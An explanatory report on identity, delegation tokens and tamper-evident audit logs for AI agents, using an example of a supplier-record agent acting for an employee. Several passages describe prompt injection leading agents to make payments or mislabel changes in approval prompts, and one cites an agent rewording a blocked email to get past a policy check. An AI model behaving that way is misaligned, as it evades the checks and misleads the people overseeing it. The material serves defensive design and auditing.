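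### From registration to retirement

A unique identifier does little for accountability if nobody knows whose it is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* gives an example from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. To make connections easy, MCP drew on a method that lets any program register itself with a server and receive credentials, which led to a large number of anonymous clients. An investigator could tell these clients apart in a log and still not know who was responsible for any of them.

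Registration therefore has to connect the identity to a named person before the agent gets access to anything. Microsoft lets companies assign owners and sponsors to both blueprints and agent identities. AWS's *Agent identity directory* advises customers to document each identity's purpose and owner, and to check regularly for unused identities. The owner should be able to explain what the agent is for and have the authority to stop it. When that person leaves the company, someone has to take over, or the register will eventually list many former employees as owners. The owner is often a different person from the principal. For example, an engineer might own the supplier agent that Maria asked to change the record.

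Short-lived credentials do not solve the problem of forgotten agents. Google's certificates expire after 24 hours, but the platform keeps renewing them, so an agent that nobody has looked at for two years can have a certificate issued this morning. The identity itself needs an end date or a regular review, when the owner has to confirm that the company still needs the agent.

When a company deletes an agent on Google Cloud, the permissions granted to it stay in the company's policies, inactive, until someone removes them. A replacement agent has a new identifier, so it doesn't inherit those permissions and an engineer has to grant them again. The new identifier also helps investigators, because an old log entry can only refer to the deleted agent. If logs identified agents only by name and the company reused `agent-supplier-updates` for a new agent, someone reading the log a year later might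 blame the wrong one.

Stopping an agent quickly may take more than disabling one identity. Entra uses Conditional Access rules to decide when to grant access. According to *Agent ID*, another page from the site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, a rule that selects an agent's identity does not cover requests the agent makes on behalf of a user. If Maria's company relied on such a rule to block the supplier agent, the agent might keep working for Maria.

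Some agents disappear before anyone thinks to stop them. Huang and colleagues imagine an online shop with thousands of personal shopping agents that each exist for only a few minutes. If one of them places a wrong order, the customer may not complain until a week later. The log will still contain the agent's identifier, but that identifier means little once the agent no longer exists.

The company should therefore save a description of each short-lived agent outside its temporary environment. The description needs to include the agent's identifier, parent agent (if any), owner, start and end times, and permissions. It also needs the exact versions of the instructions, model and tools, because the current ones may have changed by the time anyone investigates. If the agent signed anything, the company has to keep its certificate too, or nobody will be able to check the signature against the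 right key. The company should also keep a record of what the agent read and did during the run in the same archive.

Templates reduce the storage this takes, because a thousand shopping agents can share one stored copy of their instructions, provided each record points to the right version. Microsoft's audit log records when someone creates or deletes an agent identity and which blueprint it came from, so part of the link remains after the agent is deleted. That link lasts only as long as the company keeps the log, and if the blueprint has since changed, it may not show what the agent was running.

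### Systems that accept only one account

The supplier database may be twenty years old and unable to check certificates, or its licence may allow only one account for software. The company can then put a gateway in front of it, a program that holds the password for `svc-purchasing` and makes requests on the agents' behalf. Each agent proves its own identity to the gateway. The gateway checks whether that agent may edit suppliers, logs the agent and the request, and passes the request on:

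`14:02:11 agent-supplier-updates run=8812 UPDATE supplier/4471 forwarded as svc-purchasing`

The database still logs only `svc-purchasing`, so an investigator has to match its log with the gateway's, as with the orchestrator's log in the earlier example. The gateway's log is better evidence of which agent acted, because the gateway has checked a credential that the agent presented, while an orchestrator may record an agent's name without checking it. The gateway can also enforce separate permissions for each agent, so the company can give the reporting agent read-only access even though the account behind the gateway can edit anything.

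The gateway's log, like the orchestrator's, is complete only if nobody can reach the database another way, so the company has to change the old password and preferably block all other network connections to the database. All database access then depends on the gateway, and an attacker who takes it over can act as any of the twelve agents.

Cloud providers already sell parts of this arrangement. In one of Google's configurations, a central service encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never receives the originals. AWS's gateway logs its activity to CloudTrail, and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway event types* states that the management entries in that log identify who made each request.

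A tool server that uses MCP can create the same gap even if nobody planned a gateway. The agent authenticates to the server, which then makes its own request to another system, such as the customer database. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that MCP has not fully standardised how the server should authenticate for that second step, and that developers often build their own solution. If the server uses one account for every agent, the agent's identity may appear in the server's log, but the database will record only the shared account. A buyer should therefore ask to see a log entry from the final system, because a demonstration of the agent logging in to the server doesn't show whether its identity reaches that system.

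### More identities to look after

An agent with its own account may need access to several systems. Huang and colleagues describe a supply chain agent that might need keys for a shipping provider, a warehouse, a customs service and the company's own planning system. Twelve such agents would need 48 keys, and someone has to store, replace and eventually cancel each one. A company that replaces shared accounts with 48 permanent keys could easily end up less secure than before.

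Workload identity reduces the number of secrets because an agent can use one identity with every system that accepts it. Systems that don't accept it still need keys, which the company can keep in a vault so that the agents don't each store a copy. The vault can record which agent retrieved which key. But if all twelve agents retrieve the same key for the shipping provider, the provider will see a single customer account, and the company will again have to rely on its own records.

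Permissions are most of the upkeep, but a company can get much of the convenience of a shared account while keeping its agents' identities separate. Google Cloud lets an administrator give a permission to every agent in a project with one command. The company could grant all twelve agents basic access this way, then give only the supplier agent the right to edit suppliers. Each agent still presents its own identity, so the log shows which one acted. A company that shares an account mainly to avoid setting up the same permissions twelve times has little reason to continue.

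### When someone steals the token

In August 2025, attackers took data from the Salesforce customer databases of hundreds of companies. They used tokens they had copied from the systems of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. The companies had connected Drift to Salesforce so that it could read and update their sales records.

Drift had its own identity in each customer's Salesforce system rather than a service account shared with other programs, so a log entry naming Drift correctly identified whose credential had been used. But the thieves used the same credential as Drift itself, and a reader who relied on the name alone would have blamed the chatbot for the theft. Investigators could look for other clues, such as unfamiliar network addresses. Separate accounts do not prevent the theft of an agent's identity, which OWASP covers under identity spoofing (T9).

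The tokens were vulnerable because they worked for anyone who presented them. A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copy, but an hour is long enough to download a database. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. One well-established protection is to bind the token to a key.

The issuer puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. When the agent presents the token, it must also prove it holds the matching private key by signing something specific to that connection or request. The target system compares the agent's public key with the fingerprint and refuses the request if they don't match. The private key never travels with the token, so a thief who copies the token from a log file or an intercepted message can't produce the signature.

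Google Cloud does this by default for agents' access to its own services. When an agent connects directly, both sides present certificates. When it goes through Google's gateway, it also signs a proof of possession. If someone uses the token outside the agent's runtime environment, Google rejects it. Customers can turn the protection off, for example to let agents share tokens, but Google strongly discourages this. Sharing tokens would also bring back the traceability problem that separate identities are meant to solve.

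Key-bound tokens work only if both sides support them. A chatbot company can't use them to protect its customers' Salesforce records unless Salesforce checks the key. Many outside services still accept an ordinary API key. Google's vault can store such keys, but the services will still accept a stolen copy.

Binding might not have stopped the Drift attackers either, because they had got into the systems where the tokens were kept. If the private keys had been stored beside the tokens, the attackers could have copied both. With keys that never left the running workload, they would have had to take over Drift's software and send their requests from there. That is harder to do and easier for Salesloft to notice and shut off, but during the takeover every request would still have carried a valid proof that it came from Drift.

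## Recording whom the agent acted for

Once the supplier agent has its own account, the database's log identifies the agent but not which of 40 employees asked it to change supplier 4471. If the company instead has the agent log in as Maria, the log shows only her name. To record both, the agent needs a credential that contains both names.

The most established way to create one uses OAuth, a set of standards for giving a program limited access on someone's behalf without giving it their password. An authorisation server checks who is asking and issues access tokens, which target systems then accept. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, define how a program can trade one token for another. They distinguish acting as the user, where the target system can't tell the agent from Maria, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity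 and represents her. (Their term for acting as the user is "impersonation", even when everyone has agreed to it.)

| How the agent logs in | Name in the database's log | Who could be behind the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account | `svc-purchasing` | 12 agents × 40 employees = 480 pairs |
| The agent's own account | `agent-supplier-updates` | 1 agent × 40 employees = 40 pairs |
| Maria's login | `maria` | Maria alone, or with any of 12 agents: 13 possibilities |
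| Delegation | `maria` and `agent-supplier-updates` | 1 pair |

### The exchange, step by step

1. Maria signs in, and the agent software receives a token that identifies her. The token is meant only for the authorisation server, so the database would refuse it if the agent tried to log in with it directly.
2. The agent obtains a token that proves its own identity.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, Maria's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also states which system it wants to use and what it wants to do there.
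4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Maria. Her token can include a field called `may_act` that identifies who may do so.
5. The server issues a new, signed token for the supplier database.
6. The agent presents the new token. The database checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions, makes the change and logs both names.

The new token might contain this:

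```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://suppliers.example.com",
  "exp": 1791295500,
  "scope": "suppliers:edit",
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-supplier-updates" }
}
```

The top-level `sub` is the subject, the person the agent acts for, and `act` identifies the actor. The issuer is `iss`, and `aud` is the audience, the system that should accept the token. The long number is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, which here comes to 14:05 UTC on 6 October. The database can now write:

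`2026-10-06 14:02:11 user=maria actor=agent-supplier-updates UPDATE supplier/4471 OK`

Only one of the 480 pairs fits this entry. If Maria had two runs of the supplier agent open at 14:02, the entry would not show which run it came from. The issuer could fix this by adding the run number to the token.

A company can adopt token exchange and still get a log that names only Maria, because the agent's own token, the `actor_token`, is optional. If the agent leaves it out, the exchange produces a token for acting as the user. Even if the agent includes it, the authorisation server's configuration determines whether the new token contains both names. The company should therefore set the server to refuse requests without an `actor_token`, and check a few issued tokens to confirm that they contain both names.

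The database also has to log the `act` field. Software normally ignores token fields it doesn't recognise, so an older database might accept the token and log only `maria`, as if she had logged in herself. It makes sense to upgrade the logging before introducing delegation.

### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the supplier agent doesn't edit the database itself but passes the job to a second agent that specialises in writing records. The second agent makes another exchange, with the token it received as the `subject_token` and its own identity as the `actor_token`. The result has one `act` field inside another:

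```
"sub": "maria",
"act": {
  "sub": "agent-record-writer",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-supplier-updates" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one now making the request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Maria remains the subject throughout.

Jones and colleagues require the database to consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the change. Earlier actors nested in the token are "informational only". If the company discovers that someone has hijacked the supplier agent, the database can't refuse the record-writing agent's request on the basis of the nested name. The authorisation server has to prevent the request by refusing the token exchange.

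An investigator can use the nested names, but they are only as reliable as the server that wrote them, because in plain token exchange the earlier agents don't sign anything. The standard also doesn't specify what a server should do when the same agent exchanges a token twice, so one product might list the agent twice and another once. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the path from one exchange to the next. An auditor who receives a token with a single actor therefore can't be sure that there were no others.

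Other designs put more of the evidence in the delegation chain itself. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which first records what the person authorised, then adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the chain without contacting a server. That would suit a dispute between companies, but every agent in the chain has to take part in the protocol.

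### Authority that can only shrink

The chain should also limit what each agent can do. *SARC* defines the authority at any point as the intersection of everyone's authority up to there, meaning only what every link permits:

authority of the chain = Maria's ∩ supplier agent's ∩ record-writing agent's

Suppose Maria may read suppliers, edit them and approve invoices. The supplier agent may read suppliers, edit them and send email, while the record-writing agent may read, edit and delete them. All three share only the permissions to read and edit, so the record-writing agent can't delete a supplier while working for Maria, although its own account permits it. If a trainee who may only read suppliers asks for an edit, it fails. Adding another agent to the chain can remove permissions but never add any, and if no permissions are left, *SARC* stops the work.

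A strict intersection has a drawback that *SARC* does not discuss. The agent at the top must have every permission its helpers will need, because a helper can't use a permission the top agent lacks. If a helper has to read the company's inbox, the supplier agent needs permission to read it too, which makes the supplier agent a more attractive target. A designer could avoid this by separating the right to do something from the right to ask another agent to do it, but would then need a more complicated rule than an intersection.

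Token exchange doesn't enforce the intersection by itself. Jones and colleagues suggest narrow scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but the authorisation server's policy determines what each new token permits. The database isn't allowed to consider earlier actors, so the token's scope must already reflect their limits when it reaches the database.

*Authorization Architectures* describes what happens when that step is missing. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden text that requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. If the finance agent had received a token that allowed only reading, the payment would have failed, even though both agents had been fooled.

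Every exchange also adds a delay, because the agent has to contact the authorisation server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* compares this with two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add restrictions to a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. This is faster for large networks of agents, but the tokens are harder to cancel. If Maria withdraws her permission, there may be no quick way to cancel copies that agents have already passed on. For twelve agents in one company, being able to stop them centrally is probably worth the extra delay.

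Some actions need more than one person's authority. A change of bank details might require both Maria's request and a finance manager's approval. *SARC* requires everyone's authority by default and makes the designer state when any one person's is enough. An ordinary exchanged token has a single subject, so the company would need an extra field or a separate record for the manager. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* found no popular protocol for an agent that serves a whole team, such as one that takes instructions from everybody in a chat channel.

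### Reconstructing work by several agents

Even with nested names, an investigator may struggle to piece together what several agents did. *Authorization Architectures* explains why this is harder than auditing one application. In an ordinary application, the log links a change to a session, and the session to the person who logged in. With several agents, the events are in different logs, which may be in different formats and controlled by different organisations, and the agents may have been working at the same time. A shared task number would help match the events, but `act` does not provide one.

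Information about the task can also be lost when one agent hands it to another. Maria might have asked the agent to update the supplier's details "if the letter looks genuine". The supplier agent shortens this to "update supplier 4471". The final token still identifies Maria and both agents, but it omits her condition. An investigator would have to find it in the supplier agent's own records, so every intermediate log has to be kept long enough. If one team deletes its logs after 30 days and the supplier complains after 60, the names in the token may be the only remaining record of that step.

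A token also shows only one path. Suppose the supplier agent asks one helper to read the letter, another to check the order history and a third to edit the record. The third helper's token contains nothing about the other two, although one of them may have caused the mistake. *SARC* therefore records actions as a tree, in which each helper's actions branch off from the point where another agent gave it the work. Every entry lists the chain of people and agents, the tool and the authority that applied. Otherwise, each action has a known actor but nobody can easily see how it relates to the original request, a problem *SARC* calls "attribution dilution".

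### Servers that forward or replace the token

The chain often breaks at an MCP tool server, which must itself log in to the target system. Forwarding the token it received would be easiest, but the protocol's current specification forbids this.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July 2026, calls for tokens bound to their intended audience. WorkOS (2026) described that revision as current in September. Under Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, a server must check that each token was issued for its own use. According to a glossary by Zuplo, the July revision forbids a server from accepting a token meant for another service or passing the token it received to another system.

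One reason is accountability. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025, earlier revision) warns that a server that accepts tokens issued for another system can't tell its own clients apart, and that clients could get around controls, such as rate limits, that may depend on whom the token was meant for. PolicyLayer's *What is Token Passthrough?* describes the danger at the target system, which trusts the token as though the tool server had checked it. In Maria's case, if the forwarded token named only her, the database would log `maria`, with no trace of the agent or the server.

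Developers still have an understandable reason to forward tokens. According to *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue on the code-hosting site GitLab, forwarding lets the target system see the real user and apply that user's permissions, and most systems don't support delegation. Apollo GraphQL, whose tool server forwards tokens, lists forwarding among the server's limitations and notes that MCP lacks clear guidance on how a user's identity should reach the target system.

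If the server can't forward the token, it may substitute a credential of its own. peteski22 (2025), in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality*, calls this the predictable result of banning one method without standardising another. The blog post cites three official tool servers: Grafana's is configured with a service account token, GitHub's with a personal access token and Stripe's with a secret API key. With the Grafana and Stripe credentials, the target system's log doesn't show who made the request. A GitHub token belongs to a person, but if one developer sets up the server for a whole team, everybody's changes could appear under that developer's name.

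Token exchange can solve this problem while respecting the ban. In Jones and colleagues' main example, a server exchanges the token it received for a new one meant for the system behind it. This was not yet routine in MCP by the spring of 2026. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (May 2026), a request for explicit support was still open in the protocol's repository, and "every enterprise integration is currently improvising". The target system also has to trust the authorisation server that issued the new token. Maria's company can arrange that for its own database, but not for an outside service that accepts only an API key. For that service, the company has to record both names at the tool server and match the logs later.

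### Work that outlasts the user's session

Suppose that on Friday evening Maria asks the agent to work through 200 supplier letters over the weekend. Her session ends when she goes home, and the agent's token expires a few minutes later. If the agent then falls back on its own account to finish the job, every change it makes on Saturday will be recorded without her name.

OAuth usually supports work that continues while the user is away by issuing a refresh token, which a program can use to get new access tokens. Jones and colleagues expect servers not to issue one in most token exchanges, but allow it for this kind of work. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that the July revision of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, partly because agents' tasks can run for a long time.

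This keeps Maria's name in the log, but new entries can still carry her name after her access should have ended. The exchange happens only once, and the standard does not automatically tie the new token to the old one. If the company closes Maria's account on Friday night because she has resigned, the agent may still be acting in her name on Sunday unless someone has built a way to pass on the cancellation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation across a chain of agents as largely unsolved. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for sharing security events, such as an account closure, between systems.

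The agent's token can also remain valid after the task is finished. Maria may complete the last letters by hand on Saturday, for example. *Authorization Architectures* recommends limits based on the task as well as on time, such as a maximum number of uses or a fresh check before certain steps. A limit of 200 edits would suit Maria's letters better than an expiry time, since nobody knows exactly how long the work will take. The log should also record when she gave the instruction, so that a reader doesn't assume she was awake to see a change made at 3 a.m. on Sunday.

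### The internet drafts

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but the rules for using it with agents are still drafts. Anyone can submit an internet draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes OAuth. A draft expires after six months unless its authors renew it, and many never become standards.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common structure for the `act` field. At present, different types of token can represent the same delegation differently. The draft would also add a field that classifies the actor. This would help anyone reading a log, because RFC 8693 doesn't require the actor to be software, and in one of its examples the actor is an administrator. The April version of the draft was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

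The June 2026 draft by Prasad and colleagues concentrates on chains of agents. It defines six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain a token discloses. A company might want to disclose every agent involved to its own database but only the last one to an outside supplier. This draft expires on 17 December 2026. Both drafts were individual submissions that no IETF working group had adopted.

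*Identity Management for Agentic AI* also discusses an earlier proposal, "OAuth for AI Agents on Behalf of Users", in which the token identifies both the user and the agent. *Authorization Architectures* cites another draft, on authentication and authorisation for AI agents, that treats an agent as a workload with delegated authority. Under these proposals, both the user and the agent remain visible. There is no settled format yet, so a company that adopts delegation now will probably have to change some details later. The lack of a settled format matters less within one company, because the same people can configure the authorisation server and the database.

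### Whether Maria wanted this change

A valid chain proves that the authorisation server let the supplier agent act for Maria, but, like a valid signature, it doesn't prove that she wanted this particular bank account in the record. Delegation also creates a new risk for Maria, because after a prompt injection her name appears beside a change that a thief chose. The entry `user=maria` shows only that the agent was working under her authority, so readers have to look elsewhere for what she asked it to do.

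Broad permissions are part of the problem. The scope `suppliers:edit` covers every supplier and every field, while Maria was thinking of one letter. *Authorization Architectures* points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets a program request permission for a specific transaction. The agent could request permission to replace supplier 4471's account with one specific new account. Maria would approve that request, and the token would work for nothing else. Her approval would then be evidence that she had agreed to this change, or at least that someone using her login had.

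The user can approve a request away from her desk. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) for such cases, a standard that sends the request to her phone while the agent carries on with other work. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has a similar scheme for purchases, in which the user signs a general instruction first and the specific purchase later. For tasks authorised in advance, however, the agent may produce the second approval itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the first. The user has then consented only to the general instruction.

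The drawback is the number of approvals. In the example, employees start 960 runs in an eight-hour day. If each run made five changes and every change needed approval, the company would have 4,800 requests a day, or 120 per employee. At 20 seconds each, every employee would spend 40 minutes a day on approvals, and few would still be reading carefully by the hundredth. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that people approve requests reflexively when they get too many. It gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate actions within seconds.

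Asking for approval of only the most serious actions is more realistic. If one run in 40 changes a supplier's bank details, the company would have 24 requests a day, fewer than one per employee. *Authorization Architectures* suggests a similar division, with narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reads, checks by the target system for medium-risk operations, and renewed approval for payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The log would still show who authorised the other actions, but not whether they wanted each change.

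According to *Authorization Architectures*, a useful approval prompt shows the operation, its exact details and the sources that influenced it, and lets the user edit or narrow the request. Maria should see the old and new account numbers and the letter they came from. The software should fill in the numbers from the same data that goes into the token. If the agent writes the message instead, a prompt injection could make it describe the change as a corrected postcode, and Maria's approval would then be evidence of something she never agreed to. Even if the request is accurate, Maria can't tell from it whether the new account belongs to the supplier. She would have to call the supplier on a number she already had.

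## Keeping logs that can serve as evidence

With delegation in place, the supplier database can log both Maria and the agent that acted for her. The entry's value as evidence in a dispute depends on three properties of the log. The log is complete if every relevant action appears in it. It has integrity if nobody has altered an entry. It has explanatory content if it records what the agent had read and what instructions the agent had received.

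A log can have any one of these properties without the others. Maria's company might keep three logs, for example:

- A database table lists every change the twelve agents make. Any administrator can edit it, and it contains none of the letters or instructions behind the changes. This log is only complete.
- A security product keeps a log that nobody can alter without detection. Only four of the twelve agents use it, and it stores just a name and a time. This log has only integrity.
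- A developer has saved the full instructions, letters and model responses from a few runs, in text files that the whole team can edit. These files have only explanatory content.

OWASP's call for signed logs that nobody can alter mostly concerns integrity. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that no field in a log reveals an event that nobody wrote down. An operator who claims that its logs are "complete and tamper-proof" is therefore making two claims, and checking completeness requires comparing the logs with a record the agent did not write. Cryptography can make tampering detectable but can't prevent it, and Zhao lists "tamper-proof" among the things an audit can't establish at all.

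### The fields in an entry

| Field | Question it answers | In Maria's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent acted, and in which version? | `agent-supplier-updates`, version 14 |
| Principal | For whom did it act? | `maria` |
| Run | Which execution was it, and what else happened during it? | 8812 |
| Parent task | Which request or agent handed over the work? | Maria's request of 13:58 |
| Tool | How did the agent act? | `update_supplier` |
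| Inputs and outputs, or their hashes | What did the agent work from, send and get back? | The letter, the new account number and the database's response |
| Authorisation | Which permission covered the action, and who approved it? | The number of the approved request |
| Result | Did the action succeed, fail or meet a refusal? | OK |
| Time | When did it happen? | 14:02:11 |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if a finance manager must approve every change of bank details and the log has no authorisation field, it can't show whether the manager did, however many entries it holds.

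Designers easily leave out the arguments of a call, such as the recipient of an email or the new account number. Zhao found this gap in a draft from an IETF working group on agent authorisation. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log entry with only those fields could show that the agent changed supplier 4471's bank details, but not the new account number.

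The result usually needs its own entry. If the software commits an entry before the action takes effect, as Keita and Homan's definition of agent non-repudiation requires, that entry can't record whether the action succeeded. A second entry with the same identifier can record the outcome. If the second entry is missing, an investigator knows that the agent attempted the change and that someone has to check the database to see whether it took effect.

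### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data with the same hash. To make a log tamper-evident, the software stores in each entry the hash of the one before, and includes it when calculating the new entry's hash:

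hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.

Suppose a log has three entries, and an engineer later changes the account number in the second. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones, which often have 64 characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Hash recalculated after the edit |
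|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads letter | `3f9a` | Agent reads letter | `3f9a` |
| 2 | Agent sets account to …7730 | `b71c` | Agent sets account to …2210 | `5d42` |
| 3 | Agent reports to Maria | `08e5` | Agent reports to Maria | `e610` |

If the engineer changes only the text, an auditor who recalculates the second hash will get `5d42` instead of the logged `b71c` and know that something is wrong. The engineer could replace `b71c` with `5d42`, but then the third hash would no longer match. If the engineer replaced that one too, every entry would match the one before it and the log would look intact.

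The forgery can now be detected only if someone else has a copy of `08e5`, so the company has to give the latest hash to another party, such as an outside auditor, who can later compare it with the log. The auditor doesn't need to see any entries until there is a dispute. If the company sends a hash every hour, the engineer could still alter the 14:02 entry until 15:00. The engineer could also delete the latest entries before then, because a chain that ends early is still valid.

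*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects a log on a machine that an attacker might later capture. The attacker can't read entries written before the capture, or alter or destroy them without detection. The method doesn't protect later entries, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes.

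That assumes the logger is honest until the attack, which may be too generous when the company that keeps the log is also a party to the dispute. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead assume that the logger may be dishonest from the beginning and that at least one auditor is honest. The logger must prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with the hashes it published earlier. Auditors also have to compare the hashes they received, because a dishonest company could show one log to the supplier and another to its insurer. If the company knows that nobody will ever check a particular hash, it can tamper with the entries that hash covers without being caught.

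### Finding one entry among a million

An auditor checking an old entry in a hash chain has to work through every entry between it and the lodged hash. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, makes the check much shorter. In the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, the software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two remaining values together. The single hash at the top depends on all four records, and the company lodges this hash.

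To prove that record 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The auditor then does the following:

1. Hash record 3.
2. Combine the result with the hash of record 4, and hash the pair.
3. Combine the hash for records 1 and 2 with that result, and hash the pair.
4. Compare the final value with the lodged hash.

Four records required two supporting hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs about 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

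Crosby and Wallach tested a version of the tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log required about 3 kilobytes of data, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it would take about three seconds to process the 4,800 changes the agents in the earlier example make each day.

A company this small could manage with a hash chain, because an auditor can easily recalculate the whole log. The tree is still useful if the supplier asks for proof, because the company can show the entry for supplier 4471 and about 20 hashes without disclosing anything about its other suppliers.

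### Whose signature is it?

A lodged hash shows that an entry hasn't changed since the deposit, but not who wrote it. To show that, the writer can sign the entry with a private key. If all twelve agents sign with the same key, however, the log has the same problem as a shared account, because a valid signature shows only that the signer was one of the agents or someone else with a copy of the key.

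Some systems sign each message with a code computed from the message and a secret that the signer shares with the verifier, usually in a scheme called HMAC. If the supplier agent and the database share a secret and a message arrives with a valid code, the database's administrators can conclude that the agent sent it, because they know they didn't create the code. A court can't draw that conclusion, because the administrators could have created the same code. If all twelve agents shared one secret with the database, there would be 13 possible signers.

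Even when each agent has its own key, its signatures are weak evidence if whoever takes over the agent's software can use the key to sign false entries. Keita and Homan require an independent service to hold the key when researchers record experiments. A company can similarly have a separate logging service authenticate each agent and sign its entries. The signature then belongs to the logging service, so an investigator also has to trust how the service identified the agent.

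A thief with a stolen signing key might also backdate entries to before the theft. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes judging whether the key was valid by when a public log accepted the entry, not by the time written in the entry. Signing old entries later doesn't help much because, as Nian and colleagues note, a later signature can't show that nobody altered the record before it was signed.

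### The evidence in *Auditable Agents*

Nian and colleagues argue that an agent system must be auditable to be accountable, and they divide auditability into five dimensions. An auditor must be able to establish what happened (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it complied with the rules (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution) and whether the evidence is trustworthy (evidence integrity).

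Lifecycle coverage is the least familiar of the five. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the text and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did the task normally or reworded the email to get past the check.

Their integrity scale runs from 0, for a record anyone can change unnoticed, through append-only and hash-chained logs, to 3, for signed logs. The scale doesn't account for who holds the signing key or whether anyone outside has a copy of the latest hash. A company that holds the key and the only copy of that hash could rewrite a level 3 log from the beginning and sign it again.

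Nian and colleagues used three of their own tools to support their argument. The first, Agent Audit, searches program code for security weaknesses. It reported 617 findings in six open-source projects (OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct). It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from a language model.

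They reason that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan didn't measure whether anyone could reconstruct an agent's actions. The 617 findings also aren't all confirmed faults. When a later version of the tool scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, it classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberate approach to trusting extensions, so the rate may not be the same for the other projects.

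The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond. Aegis also wrote a signed, hash-chained record of each call, with its full arguments and output.

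This is the strongest of the three results for anyone designing a log, because it shows that detailed, tamper-evident records can be kept without slowing agents down much. But Aegis recorded only the immediate agent and its session, not the full chain of delegation. In Maria's case, such a log might not show who had asked for the change.

The third tool hides a statistical signal in the words each agent generates, so that an auditor can work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5% to 24.5% on a measure of agent-level attribution, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, although the other methods' very low scores suggest that the measure is stricter than a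 simple share of correct guesses. The tool might help with a report that several agents wrote together, but a new bank account number is probably too short to carry the signal.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on their own tools, examined only open-source systems and never fully audited a deployed system. Their experiments therefore show that parts of the approach work, but do not show that a company could use those parts together to settle a dispute.

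They also argue that auditing is necessary even though blocking harmful actions matters a great deal, because someone must be able to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one, and find out who overrode a block. The checkpoint that blocks actions can also write the record, as it does in Aegis, so a company doesn't have to choose between blocking and auditing.

That answer is convincing, particularly for actions that look normal. A blocking rule may let the supplier agent change a supplier's bank details, because that is the agent's job. If the new bank account belongs to a thief, the company will depend on the log. The objection is right about actions that nobody can undo, since even a perfect record of a payment doesn't recover the money.

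### Who should write the log

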